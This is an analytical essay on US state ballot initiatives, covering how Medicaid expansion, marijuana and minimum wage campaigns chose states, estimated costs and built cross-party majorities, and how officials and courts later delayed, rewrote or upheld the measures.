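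Almost no legislature was willing to legalize marijuana, so looking for unwilling legislatures ruled out almost no states. Nine of the first ten states to legalize adult use did so by initiative, the Rockefeller Institute of Government reported in 2019. MPP preferred initiatives to lobbying legislatures, according to News21. Keith Stroup, NORML's founder, expected legislators to pass more restrictive laws. He still saw a first win in a legislature as the movement's next big step, because only about half the states allow initiatives.

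### Polling before launch

In a viability poll, pollsters usually read people the likely ballot wording and ask how they would vote, then give them the arguments from both sides and ask again. The second answer matters more because opponents will make their arguments during the campaign.

Missouri's Medicaid organizers waited about a year between polls, according to *Yes! to Medicaid Expansion in Missouri*, an evaluation by Roncaglione, Marchant and colleagues that a state health foundation commissioned. In fall 2017 a survey by the Health Forward Foundation, another health funder, found that opinion was improving, but the groups that met to discuss an initiative did not go ahead. A new poll in fall 2018 indicated that an initiative could win. That November, voters in Idaho, Nebraska and Utah approved expansion, and Missourians passed several initiatives that their own legislators opposed.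 The campaign committee formed in March 2019.

Organizers don't give a minimum level of support for going to the ballot, but South Dakota's 2022 vote is a rough guide. A poll for the American Cancer Society Cancer Action Network before the vote found 62% in favor of expansion, according to Reader Supported News' *Republican States Keep Refusing to Expand Medicaid*. The measure got 56.2%. With the same drop of about six points, a measure polling at 55% would lose, and one in Florida, where passage requires 60%, would need to start at about 66%. The network supported expansion, so its poll may have overstated support.

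Graham Boyd of New Approach supervised the opinion research for the marijuana donors, according to UC Irvine School of Law's *Graham Boyd*. Brave New Weed's *How To Change Minds That Change Laws* reports that he polled and interviewed thousands of people and found that the activists' usual arguments would not win over the undecided. The research therefore had to test whether any argument would persuade them, as well as measure how many people already agreed.

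It could also change the measure, as with Washington's home-growing clause in 2012, or keep the donors out, as with Oregon's initiative that year.

### Local sponsors

Idaho's Medicaid campaign began with a few organizers driving around the state in an RV. They found volunteers to collect signatures in every county, and Hall says the hospital association and the clinics took the idea seriously only after that. The Fairness Project then helped pay for advertising and the rest of the petition, and helped recruit less obvious allies, including the sheriffs' association and Chobani, a yogurt company with many part-time workers in the state.

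In Missouri the local sponsors also had to provide money, and Roncaglione and colleagues call this in-state funding a prerequisite for the campaign. The Health Forward Foundation committed funds in May 2018, and the state hospital association became a major donor in June 2019 after months of talks. Any organisation could join the campaign's finance committee by making a minimum contribution in cash or in kind. Some participants thought this was fair, while others said it made things harder for small grassroots groups and that the national partners should have relied more on local expertise.

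Wyoming had no comparable coalition when Schleifer spoke to Blue Tent, but he hoped the Fairness Project would eventually build one there. By the end of 2022, Hall was calling Wyoming and Florida "particularly difficult" in KFF Health News' *Why Medicaid Expansion Ballots May Hit a Dead End*, and she questioned whether a ballot measure was an effective strategy in either state.

### The price of the petition

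In 2020, campaigns spent an average of $8.09 on signature gathering for each signature they needed, according to Ballotpedia's *Ballot measures cost per required signatures analysis*. The average reached $14.87 in 2024. Ballotpedia's *2024 ballot initiatives reach record-high cost per signature* (2024) called this a record, although the site's later figures put 2017 slightly higher. Marketplace's *The cost of getting citizen-led initiatives on the ballot has nearly doubled* (2022) lists new state laws among the likely causes. Florida, Utah and Arkansas, for example, had banned paying circulators per signature.

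Costs varied enormously around the average. Maine's Medicaid campaign reported spending $956.74 to gather the 61,123 signatures it needed, or about two cents each, according to Ballotpedia's *Ballot measure cost per required signature (CPRS) analyses*. Volunteers must have done nearly all the work, and the figure probably leaves out staff time. In Arkansas the average for 2016 to 2024 was $21.42 per required signature.

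Cost held the Fairness Project back most in Florida. Schleifer called it "a monster of a state" and appealed to any billionaires listening to pay for a 2022 Medicaid measure, which never reached the ballot. At the 2022 average of $12.97 per signature, meeting Florida's current requirement of 880,062 signatures would cost about $11.4 million, more than twice what the Fairness Project raised in either 2021 or 2022.

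### Choosing the date

In most states, initiatives go to the voters at a November general election, so organizers can choose the year but not the month. The marijuana donors preferred presidential years because the electorate is younger. In Gallup polling reported by News21 in 2015, 64% of people aged 18 to 34 supported legalization, compared with 41% of those 55 and older. MPP planned five campaigns for 2016, which Bill Piper of the Drug Policy Alliance called the "game-over year".

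The advantage was probably smaller than they thought. If people under 35 replaced people over 55 in five percent of the electorate, those Gallup figures imply a gain of just over one point. That would not have been enough to pass California's Proposition 19, which lost by seven points in 2010. Between 2010 and 2024, adult-use measures won ten of 15 votes in presidential years and six of 11 in midterm years, though the two sets of states differed. In South Dakota, legalization did worse in 2024, a presidential year, than in the 2022 midterms.

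None of the eight Medicaid expansion votes took place at a presidential general election. Missouri's campaign expected to be on the November 2020 ballot when it handed in 341,440 signatures on April 30, about twice what an amendment there needs today. In mid-May it heard rumors of a date change and polled voters to prepare. Later that month, Governor Parson, who opposed the amendment, moved the vote to the August 4 primary.

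He may have helped the amendment pass. Roncaglione and colleagues describe the August electorate as potentially more favorable, because there was no presidential contest or major Republican primary to bring out conservative voters. Democratic turnout was 65% higher than in the August 2016 primary, though Republicans still cast more ballots. But the earlier date left the partners less time to settle their disagreements, and they had to rewrite their strategy while the pandemic kept them from campaigning in person. The amendment won by more than six points, and it's impossible to say whether it would also have won in November.

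Oklahoma's governor also chose a primary for the 2026 wage vote, and the sponsors blame that timing for their defeat. Legislatures can use timing too, since they choose the date for measures they refer to voters. South Dakota's legislators put a proposed 60% threshold on the June 2022 primary ballot, five months before the state's Medicaid vote. If the threshold had passed and applied in November, Medicaid expansion would have failed. In The Fairness Project's *VICTORY*, Hall called the June vote a "proxy election" for the issues on the November ballot. The project helped pay for the campaign that defeated the threshold.

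A low-turnout date doesn't reliably favor the side that chose it. Ohio's legislators had just abolished most August elections when they scheduled one for August 2023, asking voters to raise the threshold for passing constitutional amendments before a November vote on abortion. Voters rejected the change. Hall and the Daily Kos hosts noted that a summer date had also backfired on opponents of abortion in Kansas the year before.

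Organizers can also prepare for an event before they know it will happen. Michigan's abortion-rights groups were already collecting signatures when the US Supreme Court overturned Roe v. Wade in June 2022. Starting early let them qualify for that November's ballot, though they had only a few months after the ruling to raise tens of millions of dollars.

### Refusing states or friendly states

By 2017 most states that wanted Medicaid expansion had adopted it, leaving only states whose leaders had refused. Schleifer recalled national progressive groups warning that a campaign in a Republican state would be a "suicide mission", but he thought voters there disliked the Affordable Care Act's political label more than the coverage. Hall says ballot measures are most useful where lawmakers and voters disagree most, and she described the Medicaid plan as doing it "every frickin place we can".

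The marijuana donors had a much wider choice of states in 1996 because none had the law they wanted, so they could start where opinion was most favorable. Stroup described reform as spreading from the West to the East Coast, more slowly to the Midwest, and with most difficulty to the South. In 2015 MPP's director, Rob Kampia, called the efforts in Michigan, Missouri and Ohio "outlier initiatives" that were less likely to pass. Ohio voters rejected that year's measure, but all three states have since legalized adult use by initiative.

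Starting with friendly states gives a program laws to copy. The lawyer who wrote Colorado's initiative helped draft one for Maine, where the campaign lowered the tax rate to suit local voters. But problems in the first states can also hurt the wider effort. Sarah Trumble of Third Way, a centrist think tank, warned that legalizing marijuana in California and then regulating it badly "could really set everything back".

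The Medicaid and marijuana programs are more alike than they appear. The Medicaid organizers also began in a fairly easy state, since Maine's legislature already agreed with them and the same coalition had just won a wage increase. Both programs then reached harder states. The Fairness Project was left with Florida and Wyoming, and the marijuana campaigns have lost most of their ballot measures since 2020.

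### What a win costs

SEIU-UHW, the union that founded the Fairness Project, sponsored a constitutional amendment in California in 2026 to tax billionaires. AP reported that the union said it had collected more than 1.5 million signatures and needed about 875,000, and that gathering typically costs around $15 a signature.

1. **Signatures required:** 874,641.
2. **Allowance for invalid signatures:** at Ballotpedia's average validity rate of 78.7%, the campaign has to collect about 1.11 million.
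3. **Petition cost:** about $16.7 million, assuming that the $15 applies to every signature collected.
4. **Total budget:** $40 million, including the petition. This assumes the same budget as Michigan's 2022 abortion-rights campaign, as given in KPBS's *This group gets left-leaning policies passed in red states. How?*

The figure in the third step could be too high. If the $15 is a price per required signature, as in Ballotpedia's figures, it already covers invalid signatures, and the petition would cost about $13.1 million. But a campaign that collected 1.5 million signatures to have a safety margin would pay $22.5 million at $15 each.

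The expected cost of a win is the cost of one attempt divided by the chance of winning. At a 50% chance, a program would need two attempts on average. This assumes that every attempt costs the same and has the same odds. The last column adds an invented $20 million for each defeat to represent the setback Schleifer described.

| Chance of winning | Average attempts per win | Expected cost per win | With $20 million added per defeat |
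|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | $80 million | $100 million |
| 70% | 1.4 | $57 million | $66 million |
| 90% | 1.1 | $44 million | $47 million |

Choosing a measure with a 70% chance of winning instead of a 50% chance saves about $23 million per win, enough to pay for many polls. But the odds are the hardest number to know. A program that thinks it has a 90% chance when it has a 50% chance will pay almost twice what it expected per win. Rethink Priorities, a research group that has studied ballot initiatives for charitable donors, says many of the factors that determine an initiative's cost-effectiveness are difficult to specify precisely.

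The $40 million budget is also only a guess for California, and would be too low against rich opponents. Google founder Sergey Brin alone gave $57 million to a committee backing initiatives meant to weaken the billionaire tax.

Campaigns in small states cost far less. Supporters of Maine's Medicaid measure raised $2.67 million. At a 70% chance of winning, the expected cost is $3.8 million per win. But that is about $2.70 per resident, compared with roughly $1.50 in the California example. A program with little money can afford several attempts in states like Maine, while a donor who can pay for California may reach more people per dollar there.

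## Who voted for these measures, and how were the majorities built?

A measure that most Democrats support needs some Republican votes to win in a Republican state, but it can pass even if most Republicans oppose it. Suppose that 60% of a state's voters choose Republican candidates, 40% choose Democrats, and 90% of the Democrats support the measure. Those Democrats provide 36% of the total vote. For a majority, the measure needs just over 14 more percentage points, or slightly more than 23% of the Republicans.

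The table repeats the calculation for other states, again assuming that 90% of Democrats vote yes.

| Republican share of voters | Republicans needed for a simple majority | Republicans needed for 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 30% |
| 55% | 17% | 35% |
| 60% | 23% | 40% |
| 65% | 28% | 44% |
| 70% | 33% | 47% |

A campaign also has to keep Democrats' support. If the share of Democrats voting yes falls from 90% to 80% in the state that is 60% Republican, the measure needs votes from 30% of Republicans instead of 23%.

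### Measures and candidates on the same ballot

The next table compares some of the measures with the main candidates in the same election. The candidates are those for president in 2020 and 2024 and those for governor in the midterms, except in Utah, where they are those for the US Senate.

| Year | State | Measure | Yes vote | Republican candidate | Democratic candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
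| 2018 | Arkansas | $11 minimum wage | 68.5% | 65% | 32% |
| 2018 | Idaho | Medicaid expansion | 60.6% | 60% | 38% |
| 2018 | Utah | Medicaid expansion | 53.3% | 63% | 31% |
| 2020 | Florida | $15 minimum wage | 60.8% | 51% | 48% |
| 2020 | Montana | Adult-use marijuana | 56.9% | 57% | 41% |
| 2022 | South Dakota | Medicaid expansion | 56.2% | 62% | 35% |
| 2022 | South Dakota | Adult-use marijuana | 47.1% (lost) | 62% | 35% |
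| 2024 | Alaska | $15 minimum wage | 58.0% | 55% | 41% |
| 2024 | Missouri | $15 minimum wage | 57.6% | 58% | 40% |

Every measure ran 12 to 37 points ahead of the Democratic candidate, and those in Arkansas, Idaho, Florida and Alaska also ran ahead of the Republican. Arizona voted for Donald Trump and raised its minimum wage in 2016 (Common Dreams, 2022). The wage measures in Alaska and Missouri also required paid sick leave, as did a separate measure in Nebraska. All three passed on the same day their states voted for Trump, according to the Levy Institute's *Trump Wins While Americans Vote for Progressive Policies*.

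The same South Dakotans voted on both Medicaid expansion and marijuana, so the state's party balance can't explain why Medicaid expansion did nine points better. The gap must come from the policies or the campaigns. Marijuana's supporters had much less money than their opponents, which may explain part of the gap.

Chris Melody Fields Figueredo directs the Ballot Initiative Strategy Center, which advises progressive campaigns. She explained split votes in Progressive Hub's *Why Did People Vote for Progressive Ballot Measures and Trump* by noting that voters "don't see a 'D' or an 'R' next to a ballot measure". Portside's *Why Some Voters Across the Country Backed Progressive Ballot Initiatives—and Donald Trump* describes a Wisconsin student who considered abortion a woman's right and voted for Trump. He isn't quite an example of a split vote, because Wisconsin has no statewide initiative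 process and he had no abortion measure to vote on.

### Conservative measures outran their candidates too

After 2024 the Fairness Project emphasised that progressive issues had won while progressive candidates struggled. The November 2026 results suggest that conservative issues can have the same advantage over candidates. Byrne (2026), writing for Ballotpedia, compared measures in five policy areas with one candidate race in each state, usually the one for governor. The five areas did not include Medicaid, wages or marijuana, and the counts were unofficial as of November 5.

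In all four states that voted on abortion, the abortion-rights side got a larger share than the Democratic candidate. But voter identification measures also got a larger share than the Republican candidate in all six states where Byrne could compare them, as did tougher criminal justice measures in four states. Proposals to raise or extend taxes on the rich in California and Colorado got a smaller share than the Democrats.

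A measure can win a larger share of the vote than a weak candidate and still lose. Colorado's Amendment 81, which would have made police notify federal immigration authorities after certain arrests led to charges, lost with 45.3% of the vote, while the Republican candidate for governor got 34.0%.

In Nevada, 63.2% of voters approved a right to abortion and 62.4% approved a voter identification requirement. These shares add up to 125.6%, so if nearly everyone answered both questions, at least a quarter of voters supported both. Aaron Ford, the new Democratic governor, opposed the identification requirement and won 51.5% of the vote. By the same arithmetic, at least 14% of voters, or more than a quarter of Ford's supporters, voted for both him and the requirement.

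### What local results can and can't show

Statewide totals can prove that some people split their votes, as in Nevada, but they rarely show how many. In Idaho, Medicaid expansion got 60.6% of the vote, while the Democratic candidate for governor, Paulette Jordan, got 38%. Voters for minor candidates and people who skipped the governor's race add about 3%. Even if all these people voted for expansion, roughly three in ten supporters of the Republican, Brad Little, must have done so too. If only 90% of Jordan's voters supported it, the share of Little's voters who did was closer to four in ten.

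County and precinct results are more detailed but easy to misread. The Kansas City Star found that Missouri's 2024 wage measure won majorities even in counties that voted heavily for Trump, according to ZNetwork's *Voters Chose Economic Populism at the State Level*. If 70 of 100 voters in a county chose Trump and 52 supported the measure, at least 22 Trump voters must have supported it, because only 30 people didn't vote for Trump. But the other 48 Trump voters, a majority of the 70, could still have voted no.

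Counts of counties say even less about people, because a county with a thousand voters counts as much as one with half a million.

The most careful study of an expansion vote, Matsa and Miller's *Who Votes for Medicaid Expansion* (2019), has the same limitation, because it compares areas rather than individual voters. It examined Maine's 2017 referendum. Among areas with similar levels of education, those with more uninsured people who would qualify for coverage tended to vote yes, and those with more high-income people tended to vote no. Support was also higher in areas with more hospital employees, but lower in areas with more of the other health professionals, whose incomes might fall under expansion.

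This pattern may reflect self-interest, but the study has no data on how individual hospital workers voted. People who live near a large hospital may value it without working there, and neighbors of uninsured people may vote yes on their behalf. Separating these explanations would require surveys of voters or anonymous records of whole ballots.

Matsa and Miller also used Maine's results to model votes in the 18 states that hadn't yet expanded Medicaid, and predicted that expansion would pass in only five. Six of those states have since voted, and all six approved it, so the model was wrong about at least one, and probably more unless all five predicted wins were among the six. Maine may have been a poor guide to Oklahoma or Utah, or campaigns there may have won over voters counted as opponents in the model.

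### How often liberal measures pass

The Center for Work & Democracy's *Majority Rules 2025* (2025) is based on the 15 years of initiatives mentioned earlier. The center calls measures "egalitarian" if they equalize rights, resources or decision-making power, and calls egalitarian measures "redistributive" if they move wealth from the rich to the poor, as a higher minimum wage does. According to a team member's article for Common Dreams, 65.63% of egalitarian initiatives and 75% of redistributive ones passed. The redistributive initiatives passed 92% of the time in red states and 61.29% in blue states.

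The red-state win rate is probably based on a small number of measures. The percentages fit 23 wins out of 25 in red states and 19 out of 31 in blue states, for a total of 42 out of 56, or exactly 75%. If those are the counts, adding the 2026 defeat of Oklahoma's minimum wage measure would lower the red-state rate to 88%.

Some conservative measures pass just as reliably. In 2024 eight state legislatures referred bans on noncitizen voting to the ballot, and voters approved every one, according to Ballotpedia's *Analysis of the 2024 statewide ballot measures*. Legislators, though, can choose to refer measures they expect to win.

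Success rates for initiatives also depend on which policies legislatures have already passed. New America's *A Case for Responsibly Expanding Citizen Led Policymaking in the United States* argues that initiatives help policy reflect majority preferences, particularly where gerrymandering or a partisan supermajority shields lawmakers from voters. A Republican legislature can pass popular conservative ideas itself, so the conservative ideas that need a petition may be less popular, while popular liberal ideas go unpassed.

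The same thing happens in reverse in blue states. California's legislature passed a $15 minimum wage, which left voters to decide on $18, and they rejected it. Carnegie Endowment (2024) suggests another reason for that year's liberal defeats in California: in pre-election polling, most voters thought there were too many propositions and that their effects could be hard to understand.

Health care seems to be a good subject for a ballot measure anywhere. WashU's *Health-related ballot measures more likely to pass* describes a study of 448 statewide measures in 34 states between 2010 and 2024, 96 of them on health care. About 70% of the health measures passed, compared with 63% of the others. After adjusting for other factors, the researchers found health measures more than twice as likely to pass, or more than 3.5 times as likely when measures on "moral" issues such as abortion were excluded.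 These figures must be odds ratios, since twice 63% is more than 100%. The Center for Work & Democracy's pass rate for egalitarian initiatives falls between 63% and 70%, so those initiatives don't seem unusually popular as a group.

### The Idaho campaign

Organizers from Reclaim Idaho, a volunteer group that Luke Mayville helped lead, drove around the state in a green RV. They needed 56,192 signatures and had to meet a signature requirement in at least 18 of Idaho's 35 legislative districts. Kelly Hall told Daily Kos that they had planned to rely entirely on volunteers, but the Fairness Project later helped pay to finish the petition. The campaign gathered over 70,000 signatures, and the measure qualified on July 17, 2018, less than four months before the vote.

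Hall said it's hard to explain to Democrats and independents in a state like Idaho why they should keep voting when their candidates never win. Organizers there build their networks around ballot measures instead of a party. A rule requiring signatures from many districts is expensive for a campaign that hires people in the largest city, but it suited a group that already had volunteers across the state.

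The hospitals and clinics joined after the volunteers had shown that the petition could succeed. A second committee, Idahoans for Healthcare, worked alongside Reclaim Idaho, and the Fairness Project provided about a quarter of the supporters' money. The opponents' new committee, Work, Not Obamacare PAC, was an offshoot of the Idaho Freedom Foundation, a conservative policy group. Its name tied the measure to Barack Obama, whom most Idaho voters had opposed.

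Supporters gave reasons for expansion that didn't involve Barack Obama. The sheriffs' association said it would reduce drug overdoses and the burden on law enforcement. The association also said it would help the finances of Idaho's counties, which were then paying some of the medical bills of poor residents without insurance. Chobani, the yogurt company, said many of its part-time workers could benefit. Hospitals would treat fewer patients who couldn't pay.

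All three had something to gain. An employer whose part-time workers get Medicaid, for example, has less reason to insure them itself. That self-interest probably made the three more believable to conservative voters than a national health group would have been.

Jordan and the outgoing Republican governor both supported the measure. Some supporters wore "MAGA for Medicaid" hats. The measure won with 60.6% of the vote (365,107 to 237,567), though Hall remembered the figure as 62%.

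Idaho's result was about seven points better than those in Nebraska and Utah on the same day, although supporters in those two states raised more money. The volunteers and local endorsements may well be the reason. But Utah's measure included a tax, and the three states differ in many other ways, so we can't tell from one result how much the sheriffs or the RV contributed.

### Police officers and parents for marijuana

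The marijuana campaigns also looked for speakers whom doubtful voters would trust. In Washington in 2012, a former US attorney and a former head of the FBI's Seattle office appeared in television ads for legalization. Another ad, aimed at mothers, featured a woman who said she didn't like marijuana but thought the state should regulate and tax it. Colorado's amendment dedicated the first $40 million a year from a new excise tax to school construction, and the campaign took its name from the proposal to regulate marijuana like alcohol.

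These campaigns gave people who disapproved of marijuana a reason to vote yes. A parent could support legalization because licensed shops check customers' ages, and a police officer could support it because it freed time to work on more serious crimes. This approach fits Graham Boyd's finding that the activists' own arguments didn't persuade undecided voters.

But the marijuana coalitions were weaker than Idaho's coalition for Medicaid expansion. Police associations mostly opposed legalization, so campaigns relied on individuals, many of them retired. Idaho's sheriffs endorsed Medicaid expansion as an association, while they were still in office and responsible for the jails.

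Adult-use campaigns also lacked an obvious person to help. Medical marijuana campaigns could show a cancer patient, and wage campaigns could show a worker who earned $7.25 an hour. Recreational users are less sympathetic, so adult-use campaigns talked about schools, taxes and police time. In South Dakota, adult use received 26 points less support in 2024 than medical marijuana had in 2020, which suggests how much this could matter, though other things had also changed by 2024.

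### Keeping the parties out of it

Hall argues for little party branding because a measure lets a campaign ask voters about one policy at a time. Republican voters who like Medicaid expansion can vote for it without supporting Joe Biden or explaining to themselves why their party is wrong. Voting for a measure therefore requires them to change much less than voting for a Democratic candidate would.

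Missouri's 2020 Medicaid campaign used nearly every method of this kind. Its supporters included the state chamber of commerce, the hospital association, AARP, the NAACP, the AFL-CIO and Catholic Charities of St. Louis. They talked about federal money for rural hospitals and said 15 Missouri hospitals had closed since 2014. They rarely mentioned the Affordable Care Act, which was unpopular there, and some of their material left out the words "Medicaid expansion". Opponents sent mail suggesting that undocumented immigrants would come to Missouri for Medicaid, although such immigrants weren't eligible.

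The ballot question named both Medicaid expansion and the Affordable Care Act, so voters saw both names before they decided. This weakens the possible objection that leaving out the policy's name is misleading.

Missouri's amendment did best in Kansas City, St. Louis, Columbia and Springfield. Rural areas, including counties with many uninsured residents, opposed it despite the rural message. This doesn't contradict the Maine study, which compared areas with similar education levels. The message may still have reduced the rural losses, and the amendment would have failed if about one voter in 30 had switched sides.

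Nobody seems to have published an experiment testing these methods in one of the campaigns, for instance by mailing a sheriff's endorsement to some precincts and a doctor's to others. The campaigns ran their own polls and focus groups, but these measure what people say after hearing an argument, usually without weeks of opposing advertisements.

Supporters instead tend to point to results. In the Common Dreams article, the member of the Arizona team credits a strictly nonpartisan approach for the success of the state's 2024 abortion amendment, which got 417,427 more votes than Kamala Harris. But the abortion-rights side did better than the Democratic candidate in all four states that voted on abortion in 2026. Those campaigns are unlikely to have all been equally nonpartisan, so much of the lead probably comes from the issue itself.

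Voters can also support a general idea but reject a specific measure. In 2023 Hall gave the example of asking people whether Oklahomans should make more than $7.25 an hour. Three years later, more than 55% of Oklahoma's voters rejected a $15 minimum wage.

### Did the measures bring out more voters?

Some of the Fairness Project's early allies hoped wage measures would bring Democrats to the polls. Hall told Daily Kos that there isn't much scientific research on whether a measure helps a party's candidates. She thinks a measure can help candidates who publicly endorse it, but she didn't cite any evidence.

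The WashU release reports that people who were already voting were more likely to answer the health questions than other questions on the same ballot. This does not show that health measures "draw more voters to the polls", as the release says. The release also gives completion rates as three times higher for health measures. That must again refer to odds, because well over a third of voters already answer most measures, and that share cannot triple. Abortion and similar topics accounted for much of the difference, so it may not apply to Medicaid.

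In Idaho, 602,674 of the 612,536 people who voted in November 2018 answered the Medicaid question, or 98.4%. That completion rate is very high for a question far down the ballot, but it doesn't measure how many of them turned out because of the question.

In Florida in 2024, Democrats hoped that the abortion amendment would help their candidates by raising turnout. The amendment got 57% of the vote, slightly more than Trump, who won the state easily. Progressive Hub concludes that the effort failed because voters treated the amendment and the candidates as separate choices. Turnout among abortion-rights supporters could still have risen a little, with the new voters splitting their ballots as other voters did.

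The evidence from primaries is mixed. Turnout was low for Oklahoma's minimum wage question in 2026. Democratic turnout rose sharply in Missouri's August 2020 primary, but the pandemic and that year's politics make it hard to compare with 2016.

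## What happened to the measures after voters passed them?

Officials who had opposed a measure were usually still in office after it passed. Some refused to carry it out or pay for it. Others rewrote it, challenged it in court or tried to make future initiatives harder to pass. Nearly all the winning Medicaid and marijuana measures have survived, but several took effect late or in a weaker form.

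### Refusing to fund Medicaid expansion

Maine's 2017 statute required the state to send the federal government an expansion plan by early April 2018 and start coverage on July 2. Governor LePage did neither. He continued to insist that legislators first fund the expansion without raising taxes or drawing on the state's reserves. That summer, legislators passed a bill to provide about $60 million from a budget surplus and a tobacco settlement, but LePage vetoed it because he didn't want to pay for a permanent program with one-time money.

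That was a fair objection to the bill, but it didn't explain why LePage wouldn't file the plan. Maine Equal Justice Partners, an advocacy group for people on low incomes, had sued in April, and a judge ordered the state to file. LePage's administration lost its appeal and filed the plan in September, but LePage asked federal officials to reject it. His successor, Janet Mills, ordered the expansion on her first day in office in January 2019, six months after coverage should have begun.

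Missouri's amendment required coverage to begin on July 1, 2021. That spring, legislators left the money for it out of the budget. In May, Governor Parson withdrew the state's request for federal approval, citing a lack of funds, according to the American Hospital Association's *Missouri Supreme Court upholds voter-approved Medicaid expansion* (2021).

Three people who qualified for coverage sued. Trial judge Jon Beetem ruled against them and struck down the whole amendment. Ballotpedia quotes his reasoning that spending state revenue by initiative would deprive legislators of their right to appropriate it. Legislators had another argument because the amendment's supporters had kept it on the ballot in 2020 by persuading the courts that it appropriated no money. In its brief to the state supreme court, the Missouri House of Representatives (2021) cited that ruling as confirmation that funding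 the expansion was still up to legislators.

In July 2021, the Supreme Court of Missouri unanimously reversed Beetem in *Doyle v. Tidball*. The judges agreed that legislators could still decide how much to spend on Medicaid. But legislators had funded the program as a whole without excluding the new group, so the state had to cover the new enrollees like everyone else. According to Simsheuser's *What's Next, Missouri* (2022), about 275,000 people became eligible 40 days late, on August 10. The state didn't start processing their applications until October.

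Legislators could still try to withhold money from the program, but they would probably have to cut funding for all Medicaid patients. *Missouri Supreme Court Revives Medicaid Expansion*, from the Show-Me Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that an amendment requiring new spending should say how to pay for it. This is a reasonable principle, though Montana's tobacco tax shows that following it can hurt a campaign.

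### Rewriting the law in Utah, Michigan and Missouri

Utah's legislators replaced Proposition 3 in February 2019. Their law kept the voters' sales tax but covered adults only up to the poverty line, added a work requirement, and allowed a cap on enrollment. The legislators said the tax would soon fall short of the full program's cost.

But federal money did more than the vote to restore the full expansion. The federal government pays 90% of the cost only if a state expands fully, and Utah received about 70% for its smaller program while it asked for an exception. Federal officials refused that summer. The legislators had included a fallback for this case, so the full expansion began in January 2020, nine months later than voters had specified. The work requirement began too, but the state suspended it within months because of the pandemic.

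In Michigan, legislators changed a wage initiative without letting voters decide on it. Sponsors had qualified two initiatives for the November 2018 ballot. One would have raised the minimum wage to $12 by 2022 and gradually ended the lower minimum for tipped workers, and the other would have required paid sick leave. The legislature can keep an initiative off the ballot by adopting it. Legislators need three-quarters of each house to amend an initiative that voters have approved, but only a simple majority to amend an ordinary law.

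Republican legislators adopted Michigan's minimum wage and sick leave initiatives in September 2018 and rewrote them in December, after the election. They postponed the $12 wage to 2030, kept the lower minimum wage for tipped workers and exempted employers with fewer than 50 workers from the sick leave law. They said the original versions would hurt small businesses and restaurants. In July 2024 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled four to three that legislators couldn't adopt an initiative and then amend it in the same session, and it restored the original laws, effective February 2025.

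Legislators then amended the laws again, this time with support from both parties. The general minimum wage will reach $15 in 2027. The sponsors got a decent wage increase more than six years after legislators took their measure off the ballot, but they didn't get rid of the lower minimum for tipped workers.

Proposition A, Missouri's 2024 minimum wage measure, also required paid sick leave. Ballotpedia's *Missouri governor signs law repealing provisions of 2024 paid sick leave* (2025) lists Missouri among 11 states that set no limits on when or how legislators can change an initiated statute. In 2025 legislators repealed the sick leave requirement and the yearly inflation adjustments to the wage, but kept the $15 minimum. The repeal needed 82 votes in the House and passed 84 to 62, with 14 Republicans against.

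Governor Mike Kehoe called the sick leave rule an onerous mandate with burdensome record-keeping. The Missouri Chamber of Commerce and Industry had organised more than 550 businesses to lobby for the repeal, according to its *Gov. Kehoe signs Proposition A relief bill, protecting Missouri jobs and businesses* (2025). The chamber's president called Proposition A a "job killer" and said employers needed flexibility. Record-keeping is a real cost for a small firm, but workers had been earning sick leave for only ten weeks when Kehoe signed the repeal, so nobody could have known much about the rule's effect on jobs.

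A full-time worker in Missouri could have earned about 22 hours of paid sick leave before the repeal took effect, but had no legal right to use it afterwards, according to Lieb (2025), in *Missouri voters guaranteed themselves paid sick leave and inflation bumps to the*. Richard von Glahn of Missouri Jobs with Justice, the measure's sponsor, called the repeal "an absolute betrayal" of parents who couldn't afford to stay home with a sick child.

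Alaska and Nebraska approved paid sick leave on the same day as Missouri, but the three states have different rules for changing initiatives. Nebraska's legislators need a two-thirds vote to change an initiative, and they exempted businesses with ten or fewer employees from the sick leave requirement. Alaska's legislators can't repeal an initiative for two years, and they had not changed the measure by July 2025. Missouri's measure, which had the least legal protection, fared worst, as one would expect, but three states are too few to show how much the rules contributed.

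Labor groups also launched a $1 million campaign to unseat the Republican legislators who had voted for Missouri's repeal. That was a fraction of what both parties would spend on the state's legislative races (Keller, 2026, *Missouri labor groups launch $1 million push to unseat Republicans who repealed*).

### South Dakota's marijuana amendment in court

In November 2020, 54% of South Dakota's voters approved Amendment A, which legalized marijuana for adults. It also required the legislature to pass laws on medical marijuana and hemp, a cannabis crop with little of the intoxicating ingredient. Governor Noem, who opposed legalization, authorized a lawsuit in the name of the highway patrol's superintendent, and a county sheriff joined it.

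The officers argued that South Dakota's cannabis amendment broke the state's single-subject rule, which voters had added to the constitution two years earlier. Supporters answered that every clause concerned the same plant. The state Supreme Court sided with the officers by four to one in November 2021. It held that adult use, medical marijuana and hemp were separate subjects, so voters should have been able to accept one without the others.

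Single-subject rules are meant to stop sponsors from attaching an unpopular idea to a popular one. That probably didn't happen here, because voters could support medical marijuana separately through a statute on the same ballot, which won 70% and took effect. The sponsors therefore lost the amendment over extra clauses that did little for them. They had presumably added the clauses to put medical access beyond the legislature's reach. A shorter adult-use measure lost in 2022, so the drafting decision may have ended the state's best chance at legalization.

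### From statutes to constitutional amendments

The three Medicaid campaigns after 2018 all proposed constitutional amendments. The timing suggests that organizers had learned from Utah and Idaho, where legislators changed the voters' statutes within months. Missouri gives the best evidence for this, since organizers there had drafted a statute for 2018 and switched to an amendment for 2020. But the change was partly due to which states were left. Maine, Idaho and Utah don't allow initiated amendments, so among the first five states, organizers could choose between a statute and an amendment only in Nebraska and Montana. The three later states, Oklahoma, Missouri and South Dakota, all allow both.

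The table estimates the added cost of choosing an amendment by multiplying the number of extra signatures by Ballotpedia's national average cost per required signature in the year of the vote.

| State and year | Signatures for a statute | Signatures for an amendment | Estimated extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oklahoma, 2020 | 94,911 | 177,958 | $670,000 |
| Missouri, 2020 | 100,126 | 160,199 | $490,000 |
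| South Dakota, 2022 | 16,961 | 33,921 | $220,000 |

These figures are rough because a campaign's last signatures may cost more than average. Still, the three campaigns together probably paid less than $2 million extra for constitutional protection, which wasn't available to Utah's campaign. After the sick leave repeal, von Glahn said that "no right is safe if it is not in your constitution."

The loss of flexibility is harder to measure. A legislature that faces a recession can trim an ordinary program, but it can't change eligibility that voters have put in the constitution. This is the main complaint in Oklahoma, where the expansion covers 239,186 people. According to KGOU's *Pro Tem Paxton hopes to revive effort to put Medicaid expansion before* (2026), the state's Medicaid agency asked for nearly $500 million more for the 2027 fiscal year, including about $42 million for growth in the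 expansion, and received half of what it requested.

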